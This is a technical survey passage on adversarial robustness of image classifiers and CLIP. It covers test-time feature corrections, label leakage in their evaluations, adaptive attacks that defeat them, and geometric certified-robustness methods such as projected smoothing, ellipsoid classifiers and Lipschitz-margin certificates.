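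The remaining gain of about 2.7 points is larger than two other test-time methods achieved on the same network (a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 0.5), but it may still be an overestimate. Mirza and colleagues approximated the gradient through ET3 because, they said, calculating it directly is unstable and takes too much memory. However, ET3 normally takes only two steps, and Lee and Kim found direct gradients far more effective than this kind of approximation against ADP and DISCO. The adaptive test also did not include a label-only attack.

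Another possible objection is that ET3 may change the image by more than the attacker can. Mirza and colleagues argue that the limit on ET3's changes is set to preserve clean accuracy and need not match the attacker's. They also tested an adversarially trained CLIP model on 14 datasets with the same L-infinity limit for ET3 and the attacker. ET3 raised average accuracy under attack from 32.9% to 39.4%, slightly less than the 40.9% it reached with its usual L2 limit. The larger allowance therefore explains little of the gain, although the attacks were designed without accounting for ET3.

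They also applied ET3 to the image encoder of LLaVA, the question-answering model from the previous section. Two steps add 7.7% to LLaVA's running time. The table gives average scores for captions and answers on 200 attacked samples. TeCoA and FARE are adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

| Image encoder | No defence | ET3, attack ignores it | ET3, attack adapts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
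| TeCoA | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| FARE | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

ET3 kept most of its gain under the adaptive attack with the two robust encoders, but lost most of it with ordinary CLIP. This fits the theorem's assumption that the logits are nearly linear around the image, which is more realistic for adversarially trained networks. ET3 helps least when the goal is to protect an ordinary network without retraining it.

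## How can the shape of the data be used to correct an input?

Almost no point in pixel space looks like a photograph, and an image with randomly chosen pixel values looks like static. Geometric methods correct a suspicious image by moving it back towards the thin part of the space that natural images occupy.

### A thin surface in a large space

A manifold is a surface that can curve and have any number of dimensions. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie close to a manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. *GradID* (2025) illustrates this with a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Each point on the paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two.

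Researchers estimate this dimension by counting neighbours. On a surface with d dimensions, doubling the search distance around an image multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^d. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied such estimators to common image datasets and found dimensions far below the number of pixels. The exact values are uncertain. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a dataset of low-light images, warns that two standard estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions and are sensitive to noise.

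If the surface has few dimensions, most directions lead away from it. Training images provide little information about how to label points off it, so a decision boundary can run very close to the surface without causing errors on ordinary images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits Tanay and Griffin (2016) with a version of this idea, in which the boundary tilts towards the surface and comes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

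This is one of several explanations. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists others, including networks' reliance on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that adversarial images become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows, but leaves open whether this is mainly due to the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

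### Projection in two dimensions

If a classifier is sign(x₁ + 10x₂) and all real data have x₂ = 0, the data lie on a line that the decision boundary crosses at an angle of only about 6 degrees. The point (1, 0) has a score of 1 and the weights have length √101, so the point's robust radius is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

An attacker who moves this point by 0.15 straight towards the boundary takes it to (0.985, −0.149), where the score is −0.51, so the label changes. Nearly all of that movement is in x₂, which is always zero in real data. A defender who knows this can project the input onto the line by setting x₂ to zero before classifying it. The attacked point becomes (0.985, 0), with a score of 0.985, and its original label is restored.

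The wrapped classifier is sign(x₁), so the robust radius of (1, 0) rises from 0.1 to 1. Projection doesn't move points that are already on the line, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

Projection doesn't help against a perturbation along the line. The point (0.05, 0) has a robust radius of only 0.05 even after projection, because a short step along the line crosses the boundary. Some photographs are similarly close to photographs of another class, and projection doesn't remove a change that leads from one natural image to another.

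A poor estimate of the surface can do more harm than the attack. Suppose the defender believes that the data lie on the line x₂ = −0.2x₁, which is 11 degrees off. Projection then moves the unattacked point (1, 0) to about (0.96, −0.19), where the classifier gives it a score of −0.96 and the wrong label. The classifier also mislabels every other projected data point except the origin, because it multiplies any error in x₂ by ten. If the surface is curved like a crumpled sheet, the nearest point may also be on a different fold from the one where the image started.

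No one has an equation for the surface on which natural images lie. Diffusion purification uses a generative model as a substitute, with the weaknesses described in the previous section. The methods below instead use the features a network has already computed, which are far fewer than the pixels.

### Keeping the most robust feature directions

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, apply a projection to the features just before a network's final layer. If φ(x) is the list of features and β_c the final layer's weights for class c, the score for that class is β_c·φ(x). The defender prepares the projection once, using the training images:

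1. Compute the matrix Σ, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training images.
2. Find its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, and so on, which are perpendicular directions in feature space. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the average squared size of the features along uᵢ.
3. For each class c, give every direction the score λᵢ(β_c·uᵢ)².
4. Keep the K directions with the highest scores for each class, and combine the sets.
5. Project the final layer's weights onto the directions kept.

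Projecting the weights gives the same scores as projecting each image's features, so the method adds no computation at test time. It does replace the final layer, but it requires no further training.

In the two-dimensional example, if x₁ has an average square of 1, the x₁ direction scores 1 × 1² = 1 and the x₂ direction scores 0 × 10² = 0. With K = 1, the method keeps x₁ and gives the same classifier as before. But if x₂ varied slightly in real data, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score would be 0.04 × 10² = 4. The method would then keep x₂, the direction the attacker exploits, and drop x₁.

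Singh and colleagues support the ranking with a theorem that gives a lower bound on how well a set of features holds up under attack. In the version used in the experiments, the bound is the sum of the kept directions' scores minus a penalty that is the same for every choice. No score is negative, so the bound is highest when the defender keeps every direction. The theorem therefore explains which directions to keep for a fixed K, but not why dropping any of them should help, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

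The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with K = 10. The attacker calculated gradients through the projection, using PGD with 40 steps for L-infinity attacks and 100 for L2 attacks. TRADES and interpolated training are forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% | 0.4% → 9.7% |
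| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% | 54.6% → 55.0% |
| Interpolated | 91.9% → 91.3% | 44.8% → 47.0% | 62.5% → 64.3% |
| TRADES | 81.2% → 80.7% | 51.9% → 53.5% | 59.9% → 61.3% |

The gains are small but consistent, and networks that are already robust lose almost no clean accuracy. An ordinary network loses nearly seven points and remains easy to attack.

Singh and colleagues report that the projection raised a stronger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 60.7%. The second figure is doubtful because AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four component attacks, and one of those attacks, run separately, reduced accuracy to 60.2%. The true gain is probably at most 0.7 points.

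### Correcting CLIP with altered copies

CLIP scales the features of every image and text description to length 1, so they all lie on a sphere. It gives an image the label whose description is closest in angle. Three recent methods correct the image's position on this sphere without training or gradient steps.

Some methods exploit the way adversarial perturbations are tuned to exact pixel positions. Rotating or cropping an attacked image disrupts the perturbation more than the picture, so the classifier's features for the image move part of the way back to where they were before the attack. Different alterations move these features in much the same direction, whereas the features of a clean image scatter around their starting point.

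Let f₀ be the features of the image as received, f₁ to fₙ the features of its altered copies, and m the average of the displacements fᵢ − f₀. The consistency of the displacements is the average cosine similarity between each fᵢ − f₀ and m. It is close to 1 if the displacements all point in nearly the same direction.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use five copies, one flipped left to right and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. If the consistency exceeds 0.85, the method replaces f₀ with f₀ + 7m and rescales the result to length 1. Otherwise it leaves the features alone. (The paper prints the displacement with the opposite sign, which would move the features away from the altered copies. This is presumably a slip, as the text describes a movement back towards the image's original meaning.)

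The directional-bias defence of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, follows a similar procedure:

1. Make 31 altered copies, using random crops, coarser brightness levels, JPEG compression, added noise and blurring.
2. Keep the 16 on which CLIP's predicted probabilities are most concentrated, and calculate m from these.
3. If the consistency is above 0.8, treat the image as attacked and use f₀ + 2.5m.
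4. Otherwise use f₀ + m, which is the average of the copies' features.

Adaptive geodesic correction, the method in *AGC*, moves along the sphere itself. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a surface, which on a sphere is an arc of a great circle. The method makes 32 copies with random changes of perspective, as if someone had photographed the picture at an angle. It averages their features and rescales the average to length 1, which gives an anchor a. If θ is the angle between f₀ and a, and u is the direction at f₀ that leads along the sphere towards a, the corrected features are

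cos(βθ) · f₀ + sin(βθ) · u

With β = 1 the features land on the anchor, and with a larger β they go past it. The method sets β separately for each image:

β = 0.45 + 1.8 · D^0.9 · R

D is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the copies and f₀, capped at 1. R is the average similarity among the copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. When the copies are similar to one another but not to the original, the image has probably been attacked and β is large. For example, D = 0.5 and R = 0.9 give β = 1.32, which overshoots the anchor by about a third. A clean image with D = 0.1 and the same R gives β = 0.65, which stops short of the anchor.

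To choose the type of alteration, *AGC* measures how quickly a step towards the altered copy increases the true class's lead over its closest rival. Changes of perspective did best, and adding other types of alteration lowered accuracy under attack. The choice also mattered in Su and Balogh's tests on five datasets, where flips and rotations gave 76.6% accuracy under attack but changes of colour gave only 2.7%.

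### Results against an attacker who ignores the correction

The main tests of all three methods used PGD images made to fool plain CLIP. The table gives averages for ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's image encoders, under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Plain CLIP scored about 0% on these images.

| Method | Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive geodesic correction | 8 datasets, 100 steps | 57.4% → 56.7% | 82.9% | 0.0091 s per image (plain CLIP 0.0057 s) |
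| ATAC | 13 datasets, 10 steps | 62.6% → 60.2% | 80.9% | 0.018 s per image (plain CLIP 0.004 s) |
| Directional-bias defence | 10 datasets, 100 steps | 63.7% → 64.1% | 91.3% | 0.025 s per image |

The datasets include pictures of pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite views. The times come from different graphics processors, so they can't be compared across rows. The geodesic method's overhead is probably low because the processor handles the 32 copies in parallel. A server with no spare capacity would have to do about 33 times the encoding work of plain CLIP.

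All three methods use settings chosen with some of the test data. *AGC* chose its step sizes using three of the eight test datasets, and Su and Balogh chose ATAC's threshold by comparing values on images from six of their 13 datasets. Liu and colleagues set their threshold and step length on ImageNet's validation images, although they report similar results on many other datasets.

Most of the benefit comes from moving past the altered copies. Averaging CLIP's predictions over the geodesic method's copies gave 40.0% accuracy under attack, less than half that of the full method. When Liu and colleagues stopped at the average of the copies, accuracy under attack across all their tests was 34.8%, compared with 92.1% when they moved 2.5 times as far.

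### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

With the directional-bias defence, CLIP correctly labelled 64.1% of unaltered images and 91.3% of attacked ones. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so the true robust accuracy here is at most 64.1%.

The extra accuracy comes from the attack itself. PGD raises the loss for the true label, so it pushes the features away from the true class even when CLIP has already mislabelled the image. The correction finds the direction of that push and reverses it. Suppose the attack moves the features a distance k away from the true class, and the average altered copy recovers a fraction p of that distance. A correction of 2.5m then puts the features at

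(2.5p − 1) · k

from their original position, measured towards the true class. If p is more than 0.4, they end up closer to the true class than they were before the attack. The attacker has in effect told the defender the answer. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage.

Liu and colleagues found that, of the images CLIP had mislabelled before any attack, 85% to 96% received the right label after attack and correction, depending on the dataset. Malik and colleagues found the same effect with a correction based on noisy copies, where accuracy under attack reached 85.3%, compared with 66.5% for plain CLIP on clean images. The correction did not systematically fix mislabelled images that nobody had attacked.

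Su and Balogh tested this explanation by changing how much the attack depends on the true label. Plain CLIP's clean accuracy on these six datasets is about 61%.

| Attack | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Standard PGD, limit 4/255 | 81.4% |
| Standard PGD, limit 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the features as far as possible, using no label | 37.5% |
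| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

The second row is the clearest sign that the standard test is unsuitable. A limit of 127.5/255 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, which would reduce accuracy to chance. Accuracy rose instead, so the attack was much weaker than the strongest one this limit allows.

Two simple changes remove the impossible totals. Liu and colleagues ran the attack with CLIP's own prediction in place of the true label, and average accuracy under attack on six datasets fell to 66.8%, just below the clean accuracy of 67.5%. Malik and colleagues attack only the images that CLIP labels correctly. Neither change stops the leak for images that CLIP labels correctly, because CLIP's prediction is the true label and the attack still pushes directly away from it.

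With the stricter scoring, Malik and colleagues also found that a correction of fixed strength can fail when the attack is stronger than expected. Their method, ReACT-CLIP, adjusts the strength by comparing how far an image's features move under weak and strong noise. Across 12 datasets, it kept 61.0% accuracy at an attack limit of 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255, while accuracy with a fixed correction fell from 49.6% to 13.3%. These attacks were also designed without taking the defence into account.

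### Attacks that use the correction

Liu and colleagues justify their main test by arguing that CLIP's weights are public while an operator can keep a defence private. But a defence is hard to keep private when it is published with its code.

They also ran an adaptive attack on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. The attack calculated approximate gradients through the whole defence and averaged them over the random alterations. The test used ViT-B/16, a CLIP encoder that cuts images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 100 steps, the defence's accuracy fell to 1.3%, compared with 99.4% under the standard attack. Plain CLIP still labelled 81% of the same adversarial images correctly. The attack had made the displacements point away from the true class, so the correction caused most of the errors.

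About 81% of these images still had a consistency above the threshold, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a defender could detect them. However, they did not design their attack to lower the consistency.

Su and Balogh tried both strategies against ATAC on six datasets, again with a limit of 4/255. One attack kept the consistency low to avoid triggering the correction, and it reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 24.3%. The other triggered the correction and steered it towards a wrong label, which left accuracy at 7.2%. Each attack used only ten steps and took about 0.65 seconds per image, so a longer attack might well reduce accuracy further.

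*AGC* reports no adaptive attack. One should be straightforward to build, because the correction consists of averages, angles and a smooth step along the sphere, all of which have usable gradients.

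## What guarantees can geometry give?

The corrections in the previous section come without a proof, but geometry can also supply certificates. Some methods below start from a smoothed vote and use geometry to enlarge the region it certifies. Others calculate how far the input is from a boundary of known shape, so they need no vote.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

In the projection example, the classifier was most sensitive to a coordinate that never varied in real data. Earlier defences removed such directions from images without proving anything, and an adaptive attack later broke at least one of them. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, combine the projection with smoothing, which gives a proof:

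1. Find the principal components of the training images. These are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Keep the first p and make them the columns of a matrix U.
2. Replace the incoming image x by its p coordinates along these directions, Uᵀx.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the p coordinates, turn each noisy copy back into an image, classify it and count the votes as usual.

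If the vote certifies a radius R for the p coordinates, the label stays the same for every perturbation δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

The guarantee holds because the wrapped classifier uses only Uᵀx, which the perturbation changes by Uᵀδ. The part of δ that lies in the dropped directions has no effect, however large it is. For example, with three pixel values and two kept directions, the certified region is an infinite cylinder of radius R that runs along the dropped direction.

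One radius can't describe a region that reaches only R in some directions and extends forever in others, so Pfrommer and colleagues measure its volume. The whole cylinder has infinite volume. They therefore count only the part inside the cube of valid images, with pixel values shifted to run from −1/2 to 1/2. The exact volume is too hard to calculate, but they prove that it is at least

π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1) · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − p)

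Here d is the number of pixel values, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The number t is how close x can get to the centre of the cube, in L-infinity distance, by moving only in the dropped directions.

All the factors but the last give the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius R. The last factor covers the dropped directions and comes from Vaaler's 1979 theorem that every flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1. A slice that misses the centre may be smaller, so the bound shrinks the cube by 2t, and by a further 2R to allow for every point in the ball.

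An ordinary certified ball has a tiny volume in high dimensions because the formula for its volume divides by Γ(d/2 + 1), which grows like a factorial. The formula for the cylinder's volume divides only by Γ(p/2 + 1). Pfrommer and colleagues chose p = 450 for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, and p = 150 for SVHN, a set of house-number pictures with the same d. The last column of the table converts each volume into the radius of a ball with that volume.

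| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Median certified volume | Radius of a ball with that volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 1.24 |
| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10^−4280 | 0.54 |
| SVHN, projected smoothing | 91.4% | 10^−1578 | 4.1 |

On CIFAR-10 the volumes differ by 1,202 orders of magnitude. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball gains that much volume when its radius grows by a factor of only about 2.5.

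The volumes also give little information about the vote. A larger R increases one factor of the bound and reduces another, so Pfrommer and colleagues use a smaller radius whenever R exceeds p(1 − 2t)/(2d). For CIFAR-10 this limit is at most 0.073. Above it, the reported volume depends only on the projection and the pixel values, so an image certified at 0.1 can have the same reported volume as one certified at 0.8.

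Against an attacker limited only by L2 distance, the guarantee is much the same as before. The largest ball that fits inside the cylinder still has radius R, and Pfrommer and colleagues found that R was similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing. The guarantee improves for perturbations that lie mostly in the dropped directions. To test whether these are dangerous, the researchers restricted PGD to the directions that account for the last 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10 images. The restricted attack fooled an unprotected network far more often than random changes of the same size, so these directions are a real weakness. However, it needed an L-infinity budget about four times as large as ordinary PGD to succeed as often, so an attacker who can choose freely has better directions.

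The projection blurs images slightly, so Pfrommer and colleagues generally fine-tune the classifier, which changes its weights. Finding t took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed too much memory for ImageNet. A defender who only wants to know whether the certificate covers a particular perturbation δ can calculate ‖Uᵀδ‖ instead.

### Certificates from neighbouring points

Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest anyone can prove from the vote at x alone, but a defender can also take votes at nearby points. In 2022, Cullen, Montague and colleagues proposed combining the results (*Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*). If the certified balls around two points overlap, they must have the same label throughout, because each shared point has only one label. The nearest point with another label therefore lies outside both balls.

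A single neighbour can't improve an exact Gaussian certificate. Suppose x has certified radius r₁ and a neighbour at distance d has certified radius r₂. The neighbour's ball contains a ball of radius r₂ − d around x, which improves on r₁ only if r₂ > r₁ + d. This never happens, because Φ⁻¹ of each label's probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the certified radius changes by at most the distance moved.

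Two neighbours can do more. Suppose x has radius 1, and two points 0.5 away on opposite sides each have radius 1.5. Either neighbour alone guarantees a radius of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 around x. Together they guarantee

√(1.5² − 0.5²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

The union extends least in directions perpendicular to the line joining the neighbours, and the formula gives its reach in those directions. The example illustrates only the geometry, because exact Gaussian radii can't rise this fast on both sides of x. The radius rises at the fastest possible rate only when the base classifier's decision region is a half-space, and it then falls in the opposite direction.

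A small rise in the certified radius at neighbouring points can be enough to enlarge the certified region around a point. In Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where the label −1 occupies only a short interval around zero, the certified radius is 0.105 at zero and 0.110 at 0.1 and −0.1. Together, the two neighbours certify every point from −0.21 to 0.21, which doubles the radius at zero, and adding further neighbours in a chain can extend it indefinitely.

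This advantage disappears if the input has a second value that f ignores. The same two neighbours reach only √(0.110² − 0.1²), or about 0.05, at right angles to the line joining them, so they don't enlarge the original ball. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the neighbours would have to cover every direction. Cullen and colleagues stop at two because the number needed for any further gain grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

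The method searches for good neighbours by gradient steps, estimates each radius from 1,000 or 1,500 noisy copies and keeps the largest certificate found. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark of small pictures in 200 classes, this enlarged the certificates of more than 80% of images, by 5% on average. The versions with neighbours took between 1.1 and 8 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 seconds for ordinary certification.

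However, some of these gains came from a single neighbour, which cannot help when the radii are exact. These gains most likely came from sampling error. Estimated radii scatter around the true values, so a search that keeps the largest result tends to keep an overestimate. For example, a label with 80% of 1,000 votes at σ = 0.5 has a radius of about 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.02, or 5%, which matches the size of the gain. Even if each estimate is a lower bound that rarely fails, the largest of many such bounds fails more often.

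Drawing fresh noisy copies for the chosen neighbours would remove this effect, just as Cohen and colleagues use one set of samples to choose a label and another to certify it. Without this check, the results don't show that neighbours enlarge the guarantee.

Cullen and colleagues also use the limits on pixel values. If part of a neighbour's ball lies outside the cube of valid images, the nearest uncertified point may lie outside too, and the defender can ignore it. But their formula requires only that the ball cross a face of the cube, so it can overstate the certified radius. In two dimensions, for example, if x = (0.5, 0.9) and a neighbour at (0.6, 0.9) has radius 0.3, the ball crosses the upper edge of the square and the formula gives x a radius of 0.208. The point (0.295, 0.9) is valid and outside the ball, but lies 0.205 from x.

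### Noise with a preferred direction

The earlier example showed that ordinary smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, prove the same for any noise that averages zero, even if the defender varies it by input. They therefore use noise with a preferred direction.

Take a two-class linear classifier with score w·x + b. If the true class of x is positive, the most helpful average shift of length α points straight along w and raises the score by α‖w‖. If the true class is negative, the best shift points the other way. The defender doesn't know the true class, so Anderson and Sojoudi use the class of the nearest training example. Write s(x) for this class, as +1 or −1. The wrapped classifier returns the sign of

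h(x) = w·x + b + α·s(x)·‖w‖

An attacker can change the label by bringing this score to zero or by moving the input closer to a training example of the other class. The certified L2 radius is the smaller of the distances needed:

R = min( |h(x)|/‖w‖ , min over j of (‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²)/(2‖x_i − x_j‖) )

Here x_i is the nearest training example and x_j ranges over the examples of the other class. The second expression is the distance from x to the flat surface halfway between x_i and x_j. The defender can calculate both distances exactly. Only the average of the noise affects a linear score, so the defender doesn't need to sample any noise, and the certificate has no statistical error. Anderson and Sojoudi give a similar formula for other measures of distance, including L-infinity.

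The linear classifier from the first section has w = (3, 4), and the point (3, 1) has a score of 8 and a robust radius of 1.6. Suppose α is 0.5, the nearest training example is a positive one at (4, 1), and the only negative example is at (−3, 1). The shift raises the score by 2.5 to 10.5, so the first distance is 10.5/5 = 2.1. The surface halfway between the examples is 2.5 from the point. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 2.1, which is α more than the original radius.

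If the negative example were at (−1, 1) instead, the halfway surface would be 1.5 away, and the certified radius would fall below the original 1.6. If the nearest example belonged to the wrong class, the shift would lower the score and move the boundary closer.

The method therefore depends on how well nearest neighbours predict the class. As α grows, the wrapped classifier turns into a nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas ordinary smoothing eventually gives every input the same label as the noise increases. Anderson and Sojoudi argue that the nearest-neighbour classifier is the better limit because it is accurate and robust when the classes are well separated. They report larger certified radii and higher accuracy than ordinary smoothing on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity for photographs, because photos of the same object against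 different backgrounds can have very different pixel values. The closed-form radii also apply only to problems with two classes.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Locally biased smoothing adds the opinion of a crude robust classifier, the nearest neighbour, to that of a more accurate one. A defender can use a better robust classifier in its place. Suppose an accurate network gives a label the probability g(x) and a robust one gives it h(x). The wrapped classifier uses

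m(x) = (1 − β)·g(x) + β·h(x)

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. With two classes, the label wins if m(x) is above one half.

The accurate network may be fragile, so the proof has to assume that an attacker can drive g to zero. The label still wins if β·h is above one half, which requires h to be above 1/(2β). This is possible only if β is greater than 0.5. If h comes from Gaussian smoothing, the limit on the slope of Φ⁻¹(h) gives a certified radius of

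R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(h(x)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2β)))

With β = 1, this is Cohen and colleagues' two-class formula. If σ is 0.5 and h(x) is 0.9, the robust classifier alone has a radius of 0.64. With β = 0.8, h has to stay above 0.625, and the radius falls to 0.48. In exchange, the accurate network can decide the label when h is between 0.375 and 0.625, where the robust classifier is least sure. A smaller β gives the accurate network more influence and shrinks the radius further.

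The argument extends to more than two classes. The robust classifier's top label has to keep a lead of more than (1 − β)/β over every other label. If each of its probabilities changes at a rate of at most L, the certified radius is

R = (lead − (1 − β)/β) / (2L)

Mixing can raise clean accuracy, but it can't raise the certified accuracy that this proof gives, because if the mixture certifies an image at a given radius, the robust classifier would also have kept the same label throughout that radius. Mixing also requires running both networks on every image.

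### Ellipsoids in feature space

The nearest-neighbour formula works because the boundary between two examples has a simple shape. A deep network's decision boundaries are not simple in pixel space, but they may be in its feature space. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class c, with a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c that gives the spread in every direction. Points of equal density form an ellipsoid around the centre.

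The interest in ellipsoids comes from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, who proved that a robust classifier can exist only if each class is concentrated in a region of small volume. For Gaussian classes, ellipsoids are such regions. A classifier robust to perturbations of size up to ε exists if each ellipsoid contains most of its class and, when enlarged by 2ε, contains few points from other classes.

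The classifier, called GENELLIPS, gives a feature vector z the following score for class c, where π_c is the share of training images in that class:

score_c(z) = −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − log det Σ_c + 2 log π_c

The first term is a squared distance measured in units of the class's own spread. The method is called quadratic discriminant analysis and is long established. Its boundaries are curved surfaces with known equations, so the certificate follows from algebra.

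Let a be the top class and M its lead over the runner-up. If the features move a distance s, the lead over any class falls by at most 2Cs + Ks². The number C is the largest value of ‖Σ_a⁻¹(z − μ_a) − Σ_j⁻¹(z − μ_j)‖ over the rival classes j. The number K is the most by which Σ_a⁻¹ exceeds Σ_j⁻¹ in any direction, or zero if it never does. The label is therefore safe up to the distance at which the fall could equal M:

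s = M / (C + √(C² + KM))

If two classes are equally common and their features vary by one unit in every direction, K is zero and s is the distance to the flat surface halfway between the class centres.

This step is a valid proof for any feature vector, even if the features don't follow Gaussian distributions. The Gaussian assumption matters for predicting accuracy. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real features and the fitted distributions is at most κ, the certified accuracy on real features is at most √(κ/2) lower than on the fitted ones. This guarantees a loss below five percentage points only if κ is under 0.005. As evidence of a good fit, they report that every class passed Mardia's test for departures from a Gaussian shape, but passing this test doesn't put an upper limit on κ.

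The attacker changes pixels, so the result must be converted back to pixel space. If the encoder stretches any small perturbation of x by at most a factor L, a perturbation shorter than s/L moves the features by less than s, so the pixel radius is s/L. This conversion is the weak step in the method, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues don't prove a value for L. They estimate it with CLEVER, which samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest. If the true factor is twice the estimate, the true radius is only half the reported one. Their "certified" accuracies are therefore estimates, unlike the results of smoothing.

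The encoder is FARE-4, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, with its weights kept fixed. A few layers trained on top of it produce 128 features, in which each class is roughly Gaussian.

| Dataset and method | No perturbation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GENELLIPS | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% | not reported |
| ImageNet, GENELLIPS | not reported | not reported | not reported | 45.7% | 31.1% |
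| ImageNet, one-step diffusion denoising | 77.1% | not reported | 67.8% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, DensePure | not reported | not reported | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the estimates at radii 0.25 and 0.5 are higher than the certified accuracies of all the denoiser pipelines described earlier. On ImageNet, DensePure's certified accuracy is well above the estimates.

GENELLIPS took 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 25.6 minutes for one-step diffusion denoising and 36.5 for DensePure. Emmanouilidis and colleagues describe this as 9 to 12 times faster, although their times give ratios of 9.4 and 13.4. Most of the saving comes from not using a diffusion model, since ordinary smoothing took only 3.0 minutes in the same comparison.

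### Margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

A proved Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without any fitted distributions. The margin of an image is the network's highest score minus its second highest. If the network's scores have an L2 Lipschitz constant of L, the label can't change within

R = margin / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which a perturbation lowers the leading score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. With a margin of 4 and L = 10, the certified radius is about 0.28. The defender runs the network once and needs no noisy copies of the input.

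L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a simple upper bound, but Brau and colleagues point out that it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. The two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the radius certified using the bound is 100 times too small.

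This error can compound with depth. If each of 50 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the product is about 10^15, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius below 10^−14. A change to the input grows by the full product only if it reaches every layer in the direction that layer stretches most, which seldom happens in a real network.

A better bound would have limited benefit because ordinary training doesn't push decision boundaries away from images, so even the exact constant may give a small radius. Attention layers are another problem. They multiply the input by itself, so their rate of change has no limit over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

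The usual solution is to build a new network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, like the network of Lai and colleagues in the first section, and train it for large margins. This doesn't help a defender who has to keep an existing network.

### Rejecting images with a small margin

A defender who can refuse to label some images can use the same inequality to detect attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an attacker with a small budget can't push an image far into the wrong region.

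Let q(x) be the margin of the original image and q(x̂) the margin of the attacked one. Before the attack, the original label leads the new one by at least q(x). Afterwards it trails by at least q(x̂). An L2 perturbation of length ε can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·L·ε, so

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

The defender doesn't know q(x), but q(x) can't be negative, so rejecting every image whose margin is at most √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within ε. This guarantee holds for any method of attack, including one designed to evade the detector. However, the detector also rejects clean images with margins that small.

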